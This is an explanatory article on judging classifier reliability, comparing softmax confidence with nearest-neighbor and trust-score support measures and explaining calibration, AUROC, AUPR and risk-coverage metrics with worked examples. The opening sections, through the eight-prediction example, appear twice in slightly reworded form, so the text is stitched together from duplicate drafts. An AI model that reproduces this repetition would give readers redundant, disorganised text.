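# Nearest-neighbor and training-example reliability scores compared with softmax confidence

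## Softmax confidence, similar training examples and how error detection is measured

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. The largest probability, called the softmax confidence, is the usual measure of a prediction's reliability. Researchers have also developed support scores, which use the network's labelled training examples. A support score may measure how close an input is to training examples of the predicted class, how well the labels of similar examples agree with the prediction, or how strongly individual examples influenced the model.

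Every classifier makes mistakes, so a hospital or bank that uses one has to decide which predictions to accept and which to hand to a person. Both kinds of score are meant to help with this decision. The better a score ranks wrong predictions below correct ones, the easier the decision is. This ranking task is called error detection, also known as failure prediction or misclassification detection.

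### From logits to softmax confidence

For each input, the last layer of a network with K classes computes K real numbers, z₁ to z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the softmax confidence is the probability of that class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this confidence as the baseline for error detection, and most later work compares new scores against it.

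A small lead between logits can produce high softmax confidence because the exponential magnifies differences. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3.9 gives 0.98. The formula compares the logits only with one another, so an input unlike anything in the training data still gets probabilities that sum to one, and its confidence is high if one logit happens to lead by four. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

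Training also pushes confidence up. The standard loss is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on test images rose because the network's probabilities became less accurate.

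Wrong predictions therefore often have high confidence. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, they had a mean confidence of 86% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 80% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs.

### Calibration and ranking

The confidence in those figures is too high, which is a failure of calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on about 80 of every 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5%.

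They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and T is chosen using held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of that network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It never changes the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property.

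Error detection depends on whether wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones, not on calibration. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) show the difference with a simulation in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. Two models make identical predictions, and each prediction has a true probability p of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model reports p as its confidence. The other reports 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence never goes below 0.9 although it is wrong half the time. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are 0.02 and 0.45, but both separate errors from correct predictions equally well because they rank the predictions in the same order. A user of the overconfident model would only have to set a higher cut-off for accepting predictions.

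Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence when there are two classes, but it can change the ranking when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the rescaling preserves the order of the logits for one input but not necessarily the order of confidences across inputs. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits (4, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.965, and one with logits (3, 0, −10) has a confidence of 0.953. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.787 and 0.817, so the order flips. Raising the temperature lowers the first input's confidence more because it has two rival classes instead of one.

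In practice such swaps change little. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved each time, but the ranking of errors stayed about as far from perfect as before. Some calibration methods make error detection worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning did so because it replaces each confidence with the value of its bin. This leaves only ten or so distinct values, so predictions that the raw confidence had separated become tied.

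If the softmax probabilities equalled the true probabilities of the classes given the input, ranking predictions by the largest one would be optimal. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites this old result to explain why softmax confidence is a natural baseline. Calibration is a much weaker condition, since it only constrains average accuracy at each confidence level. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. It is calibrated at that level, but the 100 may consist of 50 predictions that are all right and 50 of which only 40 are. Softmax confidence cannot separate these two groups, though a support score might.

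### Feature space, neighbors and training support

To compare an input with training examples, researchers represent each one as a vector, a list of numbers, in a feature space. Inputs whose vectors are closer together are treated as more similar. The vector may hold raw measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, or the output of a separate model. For a neural network, researchers often use the activations of the penultimate layer, the one just before the logits, because the network represents inputs there in a way that helps it tell the classes apart.

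Nearest-neighbor scores use a reference set of stored examples with known labels, usually the training data or part of it. The method computes a new input's vector, measures its distance to the stored vectors and picks out the k closest, called the nearest neighbors. If a network labels a photograph "heron" at 0.98 and the nearest stored photographs are herons, the training data support the prediction. If they are mostly cranes, or if the closest heron is far away, the support is weak, regardless of the confidence. Influence scores instead estimate how the model's output or loss would change if one training example had more weight or were absent.

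A network computes its softmax confidence from its features, but reducing them to a single number discards much of the information they hold. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that has 768 features in its penultimate layer. Around any given input, one direction in that feature space changes the confidence, and small steps in the other 767 leave it unchanged, to a first approximation. Two inputs with equal confidence can therefore sit in very different places, one in the middle of the training examples and the other well away from them. Shin and Kim call this only a necessary condition for features to improve on confidence in detecting errors. Most of the lost variation could be irrelevant to whether the prediction is right, and only tests on real errors can settle that.

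Using distance to the training data can also lead people to confuse out-of-distribution detection with error detection. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. These are typically inputs of an unknown class, such as a photograph of a street given to a classifier that knows ten kinds of animal and vehicle, so no answer the classifier can give is right. Error detection, in its basic form, means spotting wrong answers on inputs from the same source as the training data, such as a blurred cat that the network labels "dog" even though "cat" is one of its classes.

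Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection and out-of-distribution detection separately, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Distance to the nearest training example of any class may expose the street scene but miss the cat, which lies close to many training examples, some of them dogs. Bernhardt and colleagues found on medical images that methods with better out-of-distribution detection did not reliably detect more errors among ordinary inputs. Distribution shift falls between the two problems. The classes stay the same but the data change, as when a model trained on one hospital's scans is used on another's, so predictions can still be judged right or wrong.

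### Measuring error detection

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores as less reliable than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every error scores as less reliable than every correct prediction, and random scores give 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROCs for softmax confidence of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, so it was a good guide to which predictions to doubt even though it was misleading as a probability.

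The AUROC is a poor measure of false alarms when errors are rare, so researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the class to find (AUPR-Error). As predictions are flagged from least to most reliable, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. Random scores achieve an area about equal to the error rate, so an AUPR-Error value is meaningful only when compared with that rate. On MNIST, where 1.7% of predictions were wrong, softmax confidence reached 0.48. On CIFAR-100 it reached 0.62, but 21% of predictions were wrong, so random scores would have reached about 0.21.

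The risk-coverage curve is closer to actual use, where a system accepts the predictions with the highest scores and refers the rest to a person. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of predictions accepted and selective risk as the error rate among them. The curve plots risk against coverage, and the area under it, the AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

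If confidence ranks predictions well, the error rate should fall as coverage shrinks, but for some accurate networks it does not. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One strong model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below 5% error at any coverage, and at low coverage its error rate rose as it accepted fewer predictions. The problem was only in how confidence was computed from the logits. When Cattelan and Silva centred each input's logits, divided them by a measure of their overall size and used the largest as the confidence score, the same model reached 2% error while accepting 55% of the images. A support score that beats raw softmax confidence on such a model may therefore be beating a baseline that a small adjustment to the logits would have improved.

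The AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. An accurate model has few errors to rank, so it gets a low AURC even from a poor score. The usual correction, from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), is the excess AURC (E-AURC), which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions, so a perfect ranking scores zero at any accuracy. A perfect ranking has zero risk until only errors remain to be accepted. For a classifier that is wrong 29% of the time, this happens at 71% coverage, and the best possible AURC is about 0.048.

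Excess AURC does not remove the effect of accuracy entirely. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, so its excess AURC is roughly 0.05 for a model with 5% errors and 0.22 for one with 25%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva therefore use a normalized AURC, which divides the excess by the difference in AURC between a random and a perfect ranking. When two scores rate the same predictions of the same classifier, the perfect ranking is the same for both, so all three measures always agree on which score is better.

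### Eight predictions, two scores

In an invented example, a classifier makes eight predictions, six right and two wrong. Each prediction has a softmax confidence and a neighbor score, and a higher neighbor score means more support for the prediction. The neighbor score could be the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one divided by the distance to the predicted class.

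| Prediction | Outcome | Softmax confidence | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| B | correct | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| C | wrong | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| D | correct | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| E | correct | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| F | correct | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| G | correct | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| H | wrong | 0.55 | 1.7 |

Each of the two errors, C and H, is paired with each of the six correct predictions, which makes 12 pairs. A pair is in the right order when the error has the lower score. Under softmax confidence, H scores below all six correct predictions, but C, at 0.96, scores below only A and B. That puts 8 of the 12 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.67. Under the neighbor score, C scores below all six, and H scores below A, B, E and F but above D and G. That puts 10 of the 12 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.83.

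The AURC also favors the neighbor score. Sorting by confidence puts the errors third and eighth, and the error rate averaged over the eight possible coverages is 0.168. Sorting by neighbor score puts them fifth and eighth, and the average is 0.095. A perfect ranking would put them seventh and eighth and give 0.049, so the excess AURC is 0.119 for confidence and 0.046 for the neighbor score. Ranking C third raises the AURC for confidence considerably, because C is then a third of the accepted set when only three predictions are accepted.

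The neighbor score is better by itself, but the two scores fail on different predictions. C is an error with high confidence, but it has a poor neighbor score because it lies twice as far from the predicted class as from another one. H is an error with a tolerable neighbor score but low confidence. Referring the worst prediction under each score to a person would catch both errors without referring any correct predictions. Adding 0.4 times the neighbor score to the confidence puts all twelve pairs in the right order, but I used the answers to find that weight. A real system would have to choose it on other data.

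## Softmax confidence, similar training examples and how error detection is measured

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by labelling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. The largest of these probabilities, the softmax confidence, is the usual measure of how much to trust a prediction. Researchers have also developed support scores, which use the network's labelled training examples. A support score may measure how close an input is to training examples of the predicted class, how well the labels of similar examples match the prediction, or how strongly individual examples influenced the model.

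Every classifier makes mistakes, so a hospital or bank that uses one has to decide which predictions to accept and which to hand to a person. Softmax confidence and support scores both help with this decision, and a score is more useful the better it ranks wrong predictions below correct ones. Error detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is the task of ranking predictions this way.

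### From logits to softmax confidence

For each input, the last layer of a network with K classes computes K real numbers, z₁ to z_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax confidence is that class's probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this number as the baseline for error detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and later work routinely compares new scores against it.

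Softmax confidence can be high even when the logits differ by only a few units, because the exponential magnifies small differences. With two classes, a lead of 1 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3.9 gives 0.98. Softmax also compares the logits only with one another. An input unlike anything in the training data still gets probabilities that sum to one, and its confidence is high if one logit happens to lead by four. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

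Training also encourages high confidence. The standard loss is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on them rose because the network's probability estimates got worse.

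Wrong predictions therefore often have high confidence. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the mean confidence of wrong predictions was 86% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 80% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs.

### Calibration and ranking

Those figures show that the confidence is too high, which is a failure of calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5%.

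They also found a fix that takes little compute, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one chooses T on held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of that network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

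Error detection depends on whether wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) use a simulation to show that two models can do this equally well and still differ greatly in calibration. The models make identical predictions, and each prediction has a true probability p of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model's confidence is p, and the other's is 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 0.9 although half the predictions are wrong. Their ECEs are 0.02 and 0.45, respectively, but they separate errors from correct predictions equally well because they rank the predictions in the same order. A user of the overconfident model would only have to set a higher cut-off for accepting predictions.

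Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of predictions by softmax confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the rescaling is monotone for the logits but not necessarily for the softmax probabilities. For example, inputs with logits (4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, −10) have confidences of 0.965 and 0.953 at T = 1, but 0.787 and 0.817 at T = 2. The order flips because raising the temperature lowers the confidence of an input with two rival classes more than that of an input with one.

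In practice such swaps change little. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved each time, but the ranking of errors stayed about as far from perfect as before. Some calibration methods make error detection worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning did so because it replaces each confidence with the value of its bin. This leaves only about ten distinct values, so predictions that the raw confidence had separated become tied.

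If the softmax probabilities equalled the true probabilities of the classes given the input, no score could beat ranking predictions by the largest one. Cattelan and Silva (2023) recall this old result in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* as the reason why softmax confidence is a natural baseline. Calibration is a much weaker condition, since it only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. It is calibrated at that confidence, but the 100 may consist of 50 predictions that are all right and 50 of which only 40 are. Softmax confidence is 0.9 for both groups, so it cannot separate them, but a support score might.

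### Feature space, neighbors and training support

Comparing an input with training examples requires a measure of similarity. A feature space represents each input as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similarity can be measured by the distance between vectors. The vector may hold raw measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, or the output of a separate model. For a neural network, researchers often use the activations of the penultimate layer, the one just before the logits, because they already represent inputs in a way that helps separate the classes.

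A nearest-neighbor score also requires a reference set of stored examples with known labels, usually the training data or part of it. For a new input, one computes its vector, measures its distance to the stored vectors and selects the k closest, called the nearest neighbors. If a network labels a photograph "heron" with 0.98 confidence and the nearest stored photographs are herons, the training data support the prediction. If they are mostly cranes, or if the closest heron is far away, the support is weak regardless of the confidence. Influence scores also use the training data, but they estimate how the model's output or loss would change if one training example had more weight or were absent.

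A network computes its softmax confidence from its features, but reducing them to a single number loses much of the information they hold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show this for an image classifier with 768 penultimate features. Around any given input, one direction in that space changes the confidence, and small steps in the other 767 leave it unchanged, to a first approximation. Two inputs with equal confidence can therefore sit in very different places, one among the training examples and the other far from them. Shin and Kim call this only a necessary condition for features to help detect errors, because most of the lost variation could be irrelevant to whether the prediction is right, and only tests on real errors can settle that.

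Using distance to the training data can also lead people to confuse error detection with out-of-distribution detection. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data, typically inputs of an unknown class, such as a photograph of a street given to a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Any answer the classifier gives for that photograph is wrong. Error detection, in its basic form, means spotting wrong answers on inputs from the same source as the training data, such as a blurred cat that the network labels "dog" even though "cat" is one of its classes.

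Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection and out-of-distribution detection separately, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other. Distance to the nearest training example of any class may flag the street scene but miss the cat, which lies close to many training examples, including some dogs. Bernhardt and colleagues found on medical images that better out-of-distribution detection did not necessarily mean better detection of errors among ordinary inputs. Distribution shift is a mixed case because the data change but the classes may stay the same, as when a model trained on one hospital's scans is used on another's, so it still makes sense to ask which predictions are wrong.

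### Measuring error detection

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen error as less reliable than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 1 means that every error scores below every correct prediction, and random scores give 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC for softmax confidence of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence was therefore good at separating errors from correct predictions, even though its values were misleading as probabilities.

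AUROC is a poor measure of false alarms when errors are rare, so researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class (AUPR-Error). Researchers flag predictions in order, starting with the least reliable. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that have been flagged. Random scores give an area about equal to the error rate, so AUPR-Error is meaningful only when compared with that rate. Softmax confidence reached 0.48 on MNIST, where 1.7% of predictions were wrong, and 0.62 on CIFAR-100, where 21% were wrong and the random baseline was much higher.

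A measure closer to actual use is based on accepting the predictions with the highest scores and referring the rest to a person. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of predictions accepted and selective risk as the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

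With a good confidence ranking, the error rate should fall as coverage shrinks, but for some accurate networks it does not. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One strong model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below 5% error at any coverage, and at low coverage its error rate rose as it accepted fewer predictions. The problem was only in how confidence was computed from the logits. After simple tuning of the confidence estimate, with no retraining, the same model reached 2% error while accepting 55% of the images. The best fix across the models was to centre each input's logits, divide them by a measure of their overall size and use the largest as the confidence score. A support score that beats raw softmax confidence on such a model may therefore do so because the softmax baseline lacked a small adjustment.

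The AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. An accurate model has few errors to rank, so it can get a low AURC even from a poor score. The usual correction, from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), is the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would give. A perfect ranking therefore has an excess AURC of zero at any accuracy. Its risk is zero until only errors remain to accept. For a classifier that is wrong 29% of the time, risk stays at zero up to 71% coverage, and the best possible AURC is about 0.048.

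Excess AURC does not remove the effect of accuracy entirely. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, so its excess is roughly 0.05 for a model with 5% errors and 0.22 for one with 25%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva use a normalized AURC, which divides the excess by the difference between the AURCs of a random and a perfect ranking. When two scores rate the same predictions of the same classifier, the perfect ranking is the same for both, so all three measures agree on which score is better.

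### Eight predictions, two scores

In an invented example of how these measures behave, a classifier makes eight predictions, six right and two wrong. Each prediction has a softmax confidence and a neighbor score, and a higher neighbor score means more support. The neighbor score could be the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one divided by the distance to the predicted class.

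| Prediction | Outcome | Softmax confidence | Neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| B | correct | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| C | wrong | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| D | correct | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| E | correct | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| F | correct | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| G | correct | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| H | wrong | 0.55 | 1.7 |

Pairing each of the two errors, C and H, with each of the six correct predictions gives 12 pairs. A pair is in the right order when the error has the lower score. Under softmax confidence, H falls below all six correct predictions, but C, at 0.96, falls below only A and B. That puts 8 of the 12 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.67. Under the neighbor score, C falls below all six, and H falls below A, B, E and F but above D and G. That puts 10 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.83.

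The neighbor score also has the better AURC. When the predictions are ranked by confidence, the errors come third and eighth, and the error rate averaged over the eight possible coverages is 0.168. When they are ranked by neighbor score, the errors come fifth and eighth, and the average is 0.095. A perfect ranking would put the errors seventh and eighth and give 0.049, so the excess AURC is 0.119 for confidence and 0.046 for the neighbor score. Most of the difference comes from C, which makes up a third of the accepted set when only the three most confident predictions are accepted.

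The neighbor score is better by itself, but the two scores fail on different predictions. C is an error with high confidence, but its neighbor score is low because it lies twice as far from the predicted class as from another class. H is an error with a middling neighbor score but low confidence. Referring the lowest-scoring prediction under each score sends both errors to a person and no correct predictions. Adding 0.4 times the neighbor score to the confidence puts all twelve pairs in the right order, but picking that weight required knowing the answers, and a real system would have to choose it on other data.

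A support score can be judged on whether it ranks errors better than softmax confidence when each is used alone, and on whether it adds anything once the confidence is known. A score with a much lower AUROC than confidence can still help if the errors it ranks low are the confident ones. Even a score that performs as well as confidence adds nothing to it if both rank predictions in the same order. Comparing AUROC or excess AURC shows which score is better alone. To measure what one adds to the other, researchers evaluate the combined scores or compare predictions of nearly equal confidence. B, C and D lie within 0.02 of each other in confidence, and the neighbor score correctly ranks C lowest. G and H are also close, at 0.60 and 0.55, but the neighbor score ranks the error slightly above the correct prediction.

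## The trust score and its distance ratio

Jiang, Kim, Guan and Gupta proposed the trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) as an alternative to the classifier's own confidence. The score uses only the predicted class and a set of labelled training examples, so it works with any classifier, including one that outputs no probabilities. The method first discards outliers from each class of training examples, then computes a ratio of distances for each new input.

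### Discarding the sparse examples of each class

The preparation stage handles each class separately. For every stored example, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest example of the same class, known as the k-nearest-neighbor radius. This radius is larger for examples in less crowded regions. The method discards the fraction α of the class with the largest radii. With 200 examples in the class, k = 10 and α = 0.05, it discards the ten examples whose tenth-nearest neighbors are farthest away. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining examples the α-high-density set.

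The radius works as a measure of density because of a standard estimate:

f_k(x) = k / (n · v_D · r_k(x)^D)

Here n is the number of examples in the class, D is the number of features, r_k(x) is the radius and v_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. The formula divides the share of examples inside the ball by the ball's volume. Only the radius differs between examples of the same class, so the examples with the largest radii have the lowest estimated density.

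Without this filter, a single bad example could determine the score, because the scoring stage uses only the closest stored example of each class. A wrong label or a faulty measurement can put an example of one class deep inside the region of another class.

The filter removes isolated examples whether or not anything is wrong with them. If a class called "bird" consists mostly of songbirds, a few penguins will have large radii and may be removed first. A new penguin that the classifier correctly labels "bird" is then far from the remaining examples of its class and gets a low score. The filter can also miss wrong labels that are clustered together. If fifteen photographs from one small region of the feature space all carry the same wrong label, each has at least ten others nearby, so with k = 10 they all have small radii and the filter keeps them.

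Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, describes a second filter that treats both cases differently. It finds the nearest neighbors of each training example among all classes and removes the fraction α of examples whose neighbors most often have a different label. It would probably remove the fifteen mislabelled photographs, provided that correctly labelled ones outnumber them in that region, and would keep the penguins if their neighbors were mostly birds. Because α applies to the whole training set, a class can lose far more than a fraction α of its examples if many of their labels differ from those of their neighbors.

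### Computing the ratio

For a new input x, the scoring stage measures the distance to the nearest remaining example of every class and computes

trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class)

The score has a minimum of zero and no upper limit. A score of 1 means the input is equally far from the predicted class and the nearest other class, and a score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of agreement between the classifier and a modified nearest-neighbor classifier.

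Suppose a classifier assigns an input to class A with a softmax confidence of 0.97. The nearest stored example of class A is 2.0 away from the input, and the nearest example of class B is 1.0 away. The trust score is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5, which suggests that the label may be wrong despite the high confidence.

Suppose the stored examples also include a B mislabelled as A, 0.4 away from the input. The distance to class A falls to 0.4 and the score rises to 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the prediction looks well supported. The density filter can undo this. Every other A is at least 2.0 from the input, so the mislabelled example must be at least 1.6 from each of them. If most examples of A have a tenth neighbor within 0.5, its tenth-neighbor distance is among the largest in the class, so a modest α removes it and the score returns to 0.5.

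Google's (2018) code for the method leaves the filter off by default. It measures the distance to the second-nearest stored example of each class instead of the nearest. Even without the filter, this protects against one stray example, but not two. In the case above, the second-nearest A is at 2.0.

Jiang and colleagues also computed a simpler 1-nearest-neighbor ratio for comparison. It divides the distance to the closest class by the distance to the second closest, without using the classifier's prediction. A low value means one class is much closer than the rest. The table shows both ratios for the example and two variations on it.

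| Situation | Predicted class | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score | 1-nearest-neighbor ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Classifier says B instead | B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Stray A, no filter | A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Input far from both classes | A | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The 1-nearest-neighbor ratio is 0.5 whether the classifier predicts A or B. It measures how clearly one class is nearest, so it cannot show whether the classifier predicted that class.

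The last row shows a limitation of both ratios. An input 20 units from the nearest training example gets the same trust score as one 0.4 away, because dividing one distance by the other removes the overall scale. The trust score can therefore be high for an input unlike anything in the training data, such as the street photograph given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

The ratio depends on the relative scale of the features, and Seldon warns that nearest-neighbor methods may be unsuitable when scales differ greatly. Suppose an input differs from the nearest A only by 3 units in one measurement, and from the nearest B only by 1 centimetre in another. For a prediction of A, the score is 1/3. Recording the second measurement in millimetres increases the distance to B to 10 and the score to 3.3.

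### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the trust score is low enough, and agrees with it when the score is high enough. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class with the highest true probability for every input. It has the lowest possible expected error rate, but it still makes mistakes when inputs with the same features can belong to different classes.

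The theorem assumes that the stored examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs, and that every class has some chance of occurring. Within each class, most examples must lie on a smooth surface of d dimensions, called a manifold, inside the D-dimensional feature space. The remaining share η may be noise scattered through the whole space, but α must be larger than η so that the filter can remove all of it. With 2% noise and α = 0.05, for example, the filter would remove the noise and about the sparsest 3% of the genuine examples.

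A further condition matters most because it links distance to the label. Class i must be more probable than class j whenever an input's distance to the dense region of class i is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the dense region of class j. The margin γ means that distance need not be informative when the two distances are close. If the feature space puts cranes next to herons for reasons unrelated to species, the condition fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

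Let a be the true distance from the input to the dense region of the predicted class and b the true distance to that of the nearest other class. Let ε be the largest error in locating any class's dense region from the stored examples. With high probability, and given enough examples, the theorem states:

- if the trust score is below 1 − γ − [ε / (a + ε)] · (b/a + 1), the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one;
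- if 1 / (trust score) is below 1 − γ − [ε / (b + ε)] · (a/b + 1), the prediction matches the Bayes-optimal one.

If the dense regions are known perfectly, ε is zero and the thresholds depend only on γ. For γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement, a score above 1.25 implies agreement, and scores in between carry no guarantee.

Errors in locating the regions widen this middle band. In the worked example, a is 2.0 and b is 1.0. If ε is 0.1, the threshold for disagreement falls to 0.73, and the score of 0.5 still implies that A is not the best answer. If ε is 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.45, and we can no longer conclude from the same score whether A is the best answer.

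The theorem covers all classifiers at once because the distances come from the stored examples, not the classifier. However, it concerns whether a prediction agrees with the Bayes-optimal (best possible) classifier, not whether the prediction is correct. If an input's true probabilities are 60% for A and 40% for B, the Bayes-optimal answer is A, so a classifier that answers A agrees with it but is still wrong 40% of the time. A softmax confidence equal to the true probability would be 0.6 and would rank this prediction near the bottom.

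If the dense regions of A and B overlap at the input, a and b are both zero and the theorem's bounds are undefined, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors where the classes truly overlap. The computed score then depends on which examples happen to be in the training set. If the nearest A is at distance 0.02 and the nearest B is at 0.01, a prediction of A scores 0.5. One more training example of A at distance 0.005 would raise the score to 2.0.

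The theory also differs from how Jiang and colleagues used the score. The theorem requires k to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples, but they fixed k at 10 in every experiment. On images they set α to zero, which the theorem does not cover. The proof is a reason to expect the score to work, but its performance has to be tested in experiments.

### The experiments on small datasets

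Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests on five benchmark datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection made up mostly of small tables of measurements. On each dataset they trained a neural network, a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) and a logistic regression (a linear model). For each run they randomly split the data into two halves with the same class proportions, built the trust score from one half and evaluated it on the other. The published curves are averages over 20 runs.

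They measured precision at each percentile of a score. At the 80th percentile, for example, they kept the test predictions with the highest 20% of trust scores and computed the share that were correct. They did the same for the classifier's confidence and for the 1-nearest-neighbor ratio. Precision at the 80th percentile is one minus the selective risk at 20% coverage, so these results give the same information as a risk-coverage curve. To test how well each score finds errors, they computed the share of wrong predictions among those with the lowest scores.

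The trust score had higher precision than both alternatives across the datasets and classifiers, both for finding correct predictions and for finding errors. Its precision also generally rose with the percentile. Many of the comparison curves did not rise this way, so accepting fewer predictions based on those scores did not reliably make the accepted ones more accurate.

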